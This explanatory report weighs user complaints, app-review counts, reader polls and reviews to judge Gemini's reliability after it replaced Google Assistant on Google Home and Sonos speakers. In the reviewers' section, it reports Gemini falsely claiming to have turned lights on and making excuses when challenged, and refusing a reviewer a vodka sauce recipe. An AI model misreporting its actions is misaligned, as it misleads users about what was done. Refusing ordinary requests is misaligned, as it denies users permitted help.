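The faults that some users blamed on the transition may have had other causes on their Sonos speakers. At the end of September, one owner who had not switched to Gemini reported that Google Assistant kept giving error messages when asked to control lights or blinds through a Sonos speaker, while a Nest Mini worked. In November the owner wrote that their home Wi-Fi might have been the cause and that the assistant was working fairly well again.

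An earlier fault affected more than one home. In *Sonos lost connection with Google Assistant* (2026), a user wrote in January that Sonos speakers had stopped responding to Google Assistant commands to play or stop music or change the volume. The speakers still answered questions about the time and weather, and Amazon's Alexa could still control playback, so the fault was probably in the connection between Google and Sonos. It occurred months before Google began removing Assistant from phones.

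The Sonos owner with the Wi-Fi trouble also wrote that Google kept "nagging" them to switch, and asked what would happen to Google Assistant on their Sonos speakers if they did. Grush's warning is the best available answer. The deadline is still a problem for owners who stay with Google Assistant, because Google says it is retiring the assistant on "home devices" and Sonos has not announced a replacement. Buying a Sonos speaker now for Google's voice control would be unwise.

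### Why Google is retiring Google Assistant

In October 2025, Google called the old assistant "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner". It also said in its introduction to the new products that the AI behind earlier smart homes had been much less capable. According to Faisal, Google again criticized rigid commands in November 2026 and added that it wanted to focus its engineering, security and feature work on one app and one voice assistant.

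The first argument is a good reason to offer Gemini, but a weaker reason to withdraw Google Assistant from people who only want to set alarms and turn on lights. The second is a better reason to withdraw it, since running two assistants takes more work than running one. Neither is a reason to stop households from switching back while Google still runs both.

### Removed features and the suspicion of sabotage

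Google began removing features from Google Assistant well before it set a date for retiring Assistant on speakers. Steele describes two rounds of removals, in 2024 and 2025. Google said the first would let it focus on quality and reliability. In a message to owners of Nest speakers and displays, Google said it was making trade-offs, including turning off "certain underutilized Assistant features", while it invested in the technology behind the assistant.

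According to Steele, the second round was meant to move devices from Google Assistant to Gemini. TechRadar also connected the two in March 2025, when it reported that Google had been phasing out some Assistant tasks and that the changes were reaching speakers and displays as well as phones.

Some users in the Reddit thread that Steele described suspect that Google made the assistant worse. One wrote that Google had "intentionally nerfed [weakened] assistant so you would switch". Another said that Google had removed resources from the assistant, "whether it's insidious or not".

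There is no evidence of sabotage, and neglect would produce much the same result. If a company moves its engineers to a new product, the old one can become slower and develop faults without anyone intending it. Google has said it wants to concentrate its work on one assistant, which makes neglect a plausible explanation.

The faults of August and September 2026 don't settle the matter either. The fault that stopped users setting alarms for times such as 8:30 affected both assistants, so it didn't make Gemini look better. The failure to answer kitchen questions in September seemed to affect mainly people who still had Google Assistant, but neglect could explain that as well as sabotage. Repeated tests of the same commands over several years could show whether the old assistant had become less reliable, but showing intent would take evidence from inside Google.

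## How far user posts, app reviews, polls and tests show a wider problem

TechRadar's report of 21 August described three complaints, but over 3.5 million people had opted in to Gemini for Home by June. If one in a thousand of them had a serious fault, those 3,500 people would be enough to keep a forum busy for months, and the forum might look much the same if the rate were one in five. App reviews, reader polls and hands-on tests give a slightly better idea of how common serious faults are, though each has its own bias.

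### Forum posts

Forum posts are most useful for their detail. In a thread that Kattukaran (2025) had opened in Google's community forum, a user reported in December 2025 that their Google Home Max no longer recognised Philips Hue and Govee devices when asked to switch them on or off. Typed requests in the app still worked, which suggests that the devices themselves were fine. The user suspected the Gemini rollout but did not say whether the speaker had moved to Gemini yet.

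Counting the angry posts in the same thread as failures of Gemini would greatly overstate the number of failures. Several people who replied were annoyed because they were still waiting for Gemini, and others complained about cameras or about old thermostats that Google had stopped supporting.

Timing causes a similar problem. On 3 November 2025, Android Authority's *Forget Gemini, Google Home users just want the basics to work again* reported that complaints had dominated the Google Home forum on Reddit for most of the year. One user often had to ask six times for a bedtime playlist before the right one played. Others described items added to the wrong shopping list and alarms set in the wrong rooms. The first speakers had switched to Gemini only six days earlier, so most of that year's complaints must have been about Google Assistant.

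By April 2026 many more people had Gemini, and PiunikaWeb found their reports mixed. A user in Australia said everything was working and asked where all the hate was coming from. Some who replied said lights and plugs now took longer to respond. In other reports, a lamp took 20 to 40 seconds to come on, and a request to turn off the kitchen lights turned on the bedroom TV instead. One user said Gemini operated the wrong device nine times out of ten.

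PiunikaWeb cautioned that forum complaints come from "a much smaller and more vocal slice" of users. People rarely post when their devices work. Google's November 2025 recap had the opposite bias because the company picked out favourable comments. Neither set of comments is enough to calculate a failure rate.

### App reviews

Unstar's *Google Home After Gemini* (2026) counts complaints instead of quoting a few. Unstar sells a tool for analysing negative app reviews, so it has a commercial reason to make them seem informative, but it explains its method in enough detail for readers to judge the result.

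On 9 September 2026 Unstar collected the 4,000 most recent US reviews of the Google Home app on Google Play, which went back to 13 April. Of these, 2,683 gave the app three stars or fewer, and 1,340 of those were at least 120 characters long. Unstar searched the 1,340 for mentions of Gemini, read all 153 matches, and removed 17 that were not complaints about the switch to Gemini, such as reviews that praised it or came from people still waiting for it. That left 136 complaints, or 10.1% of the 1,340.

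Unstar measured a share of complaints, so its figure doesn't mean that 10% of users had trouble with Gemini. If Google repaired every other fault in the app, the share would rise towards 100% without any change in how well Gemini worked.

The count of 136 may also be too low. The search missed people who complained about the assistant without naming it, and the length rule excluded half of the low-rated reviews, including any as short as "Gemini ruined my speakers".

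| Subject of the complaint | Reviews | Share of the 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Being forced or nagged to switch, or unable to opt out | 38 | 28% |
| Routines or automations that no longer run | 30 | 22% |
| Slow responses | 23 | 17% |
| Wanting a way back to Google Assistant | 15 | 11% |
| Music, radio or podcasts | 10 | 7% |
| Alarms, timers, reminders or broadcasts | 9 | 7% |

Automations, one of the subjects of the August complaints, are also prominent in these reviews. Alarms come up much less often, although failures can matter a great deal to the people affected. One reviewer's cat was not fed on time on several nights in a month because the alarm did not ring. The largest group objected to being pushed into the switch, which more reliable alarms would not fix.

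One reviewer reported getting different results from the same request, as can happen with a language model. The reviewer regularly asked Gemini to turn on a fan for thirty minutes. About 70% of the time, the fan switched off on schedule. Otherwise, Gemini turned on the fan and set a thirty-minute timer, which sounded while the fan kept running.

Each month from April to August, complaints about Gemini made up between 8.2% and 12.8% of the long negative reviews. Unstar concludes, mainly because this share changed so little, that people dislike the design, since a bad release would have caused a temporary spike.

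That conclusion goes too far, because a series of different faults, each repaired and followed by another, could produce the same steady share. Gemini probably also reached more households over the summer, because Google dropped the wait for an invitation in late May. If so, a steady share of complaints may mean that the average user was having less trouble.

The 4,000 reviews are also much more negative than the app's overall rating, averaging about 2.5 stars, compared with 4.02 for its 3.65 million Google Play ratings. Part of the gap may come from older ratings, and part may be because people have to be more annoyed to write a review than to choose a number of stars. The average on Apple's App Store was 4.56, but Unstar did not read any reviews there.

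Users outside the United States complained too. Unstar checked another 823 long negative reviews from Google Play in other countries, and 105 of them (about 13%) mentioned Gemini.

### Reader polls

Android Authority polled its readers about Google Home in July 2025, three months before any speaker ran Gemini. Of nearly 10,000 voters, 55% reported frequent glitches and failed commands, and another 16.5% said their devices were nearly unusable, for a total of 71.5% (*7 in 10 Google Home users say their devices are no longer*, 2025). Widespread unhappiness in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that Gemini made things worse.

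With 10,000 randomly chosen owners, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But these voters chose themselves, and the site had just reported on a Reddit thread full of complaints. Suppose that owners with serious trouble were five times as likely to vote as other owners. A true figure of about 33% would then appear in the poll as

(5 × 0.33) ÷ (5 × 0.33 + 0.67) ≈ 0.71.

Nobody knows the real ratio, and collecting more votes would not reveal it.

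Before the launch, Android Authority reported that an overwhelming majority of the more than 8,500 readers who voted in its poll were looking forward to Gemini. In October 2025, almost 62% of respondents were still hoping for a Google smart home revival, according to the site's *Survey shows how many of you are still holding out hope* (2025). Android Authority found this somewhat surprising, given how many angry comments it received, and suggested that there might be a silent majority.

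The reaction to the product itself was less favorable. Android Authority's *Survey reveals Google Home's Gemini rollout misses the mark* (2025) covers 259 voters who had received Gemini by mid-November. 28% thought it was much better than Google Assistant, 36% found it acceptable, and 36% thought it fell short of Google Assistant. All of them had volunteered for early access, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most owners.

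Two larger polls from autumn 2026 look worse for Google but are weak evidence about speakers. In *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* (Walker, 2026), 42% of more than 1,300 voters called Gemini a downgrade from Google Assistant and 13% called it an improvement. The question covered every kind of device, and Walker's own complaint was about using Gemini in his car. In *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026), over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. That poll was about Gemini in general, including the chatbot.

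A much smaller poll asked specifically about Gemini for Home. By 24 November, 64 people had answered the question "Have you noticed an improvement in Gemini for Home?", as shown in Walker's article on the end of Google Assistant. Of these, 48% said it had got better, 27% said it was as bad as ever, 5% had always been happy with it, and 20% had not switched. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 48% would be

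1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points either way. Without the people who hadn't switched, about 31 of 51 voters saw an improvement. That is 61%, with a margin of about 13 points, so even a random sample of this size could not rule out a true figure just under half.

An improvement could also mean that a terrible assistant had become tolerable. The poll had first appeared a day earlier in Steele's article about satisfied users, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The wording may also have mattered, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The largest group said yes when asked whether Gemini for Home had improved, but in another poll the largest group also said yes when asked whether Gemini had got worse. Both answers could be right, since the polls were about different products.

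A poll in Grush's article of 3 December asked about plans for the smart home after Google Assistant ends. When the poll had 29 votes, eight people (28%) were planning to move to a different platform and six (21%) were switching to Gemini, so three more votes for Gemini would have reversed the order. Another ten voters did not use Google smart home devices.

### Reviewers' verdicts

SlashGear's reviewer tested Gemini for a week around Halloween 2025. When the reviewer asked it to turn on the lights, nothing happened about a quarter of the time, but Gemini often said it had turned them on. When challenged, it sometimes said the lights weren't smart lights. The reviewer concluded the added friction far outweighed the benefits.

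Android Authority's *Google Assistant ruined my smart home setup*, published in June 2026, describes almost the opposite experience. The writer had used Gemini since October and said old Nest displays were working better than ever. Gemini could set alarms every 15 minutes between 6 and 7 a.m. from a single request, and it adjusted the air conditioning as asked. The writer had nearly left Google Home but decided to stay.

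SlashGear's reviewer was impressed when Gemini turned off a light strip, set three other lights to red and dimmed them with one request, and said timers and reminders seemed to work well. Android Authority's reviewer complained that responses were slow and never the same twice. Gemini also refused to give that reviewer a recipe for vodka sauce.

The two writers differed more in what they needed and what they compared Gemini with. SlashGear's reviewer wanted dependable control of lights and their colours, including in automations. The Android Authority writer mainly wanted a doorbell camera, a thermostat, alarms and recipes, and was comparing Gemini with a Google Assistant that had become badly unreliable, but did not know whether Gemini was better than Google Assistant at its best. Eight months of updates may also have helped.

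Another harsh review is weak evidence against Gemini. Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026) describes lights that stayed on after the writer asked for them all to be turned off, and a shopping list that said "babies" instead of Baileys. But the writer lived in France and used her speakers in English. They had Gemini's new voice but still gave Google Assistant's answers, so someone in her position could easily blame Gemini for the old assistant's mistakes.

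Reviews of the new Google Home Speaker were similarly mixed. In Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI*, the reviewer used "turn off all lights except for the bedroom light" every night, which is close to the example Google had been advertising since 2025. But adding bananas to a grocery list took 5 to 10 seconds, even after a restart. Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* describes a long, unsuccessful attempt to get the speaker to play the outlet's standard sound test.

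Overall scores are a poor guide to reliability because they also cover sound, design and price. Engadget's *Google Home Speaker review* gave the speaker 8 out of 10 while listing recent bugs in the Google Home platform among its drawbacks.

### Tests with the same commands

Android Authority's *Gemini for Home feels like a big downgrade* (2025) describes a December 2025 test in which the YouTuber Adam Hrivnacky gave the same commands to Gemini on an Android phone and on a Nest Hub. When he said he was feeling cold, the phone offered tips for keeping warm, but the Nest Hub told him to link his Spotify account. The Nest Hub also failed to summarise his emails, set a reminder for a month from that day, or find a light colour between blue and green, all of which the phone did.

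Since both devices used a version of Gemini, the difference suggests that Google had connected the home assistant less well to the tools it needed. Hrivnacky also said the Nest Hub still used Google Assistant for most actions, but Google had not confirmed that when the article appeared. He chose the commands himself, and the article gives no success rate. Google has since worked on some of these abilities, including handling looser descriptions of colours.

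*I tested Gemini vs. Alexa+ with the same 5 prompts*, from Tom's Guide, compares Gemini with Amazon's newer assistant on tasks such as saving money and explaining the news, so it doesn't show which speaker is better at smart home tasks such as turning on a lamp.

A useful comparison would repeat the same household commands on Gemini, Google Assistant and Alexa+, in the same home and with the same lamps. A tester would need nearly 600 attempts with each assistant, or about a month at 20 requests a day, for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 95% one. But a fault as large as the one SlashGear's reviewer described, with a quarter of light commands failing, would normally show up within a few days.
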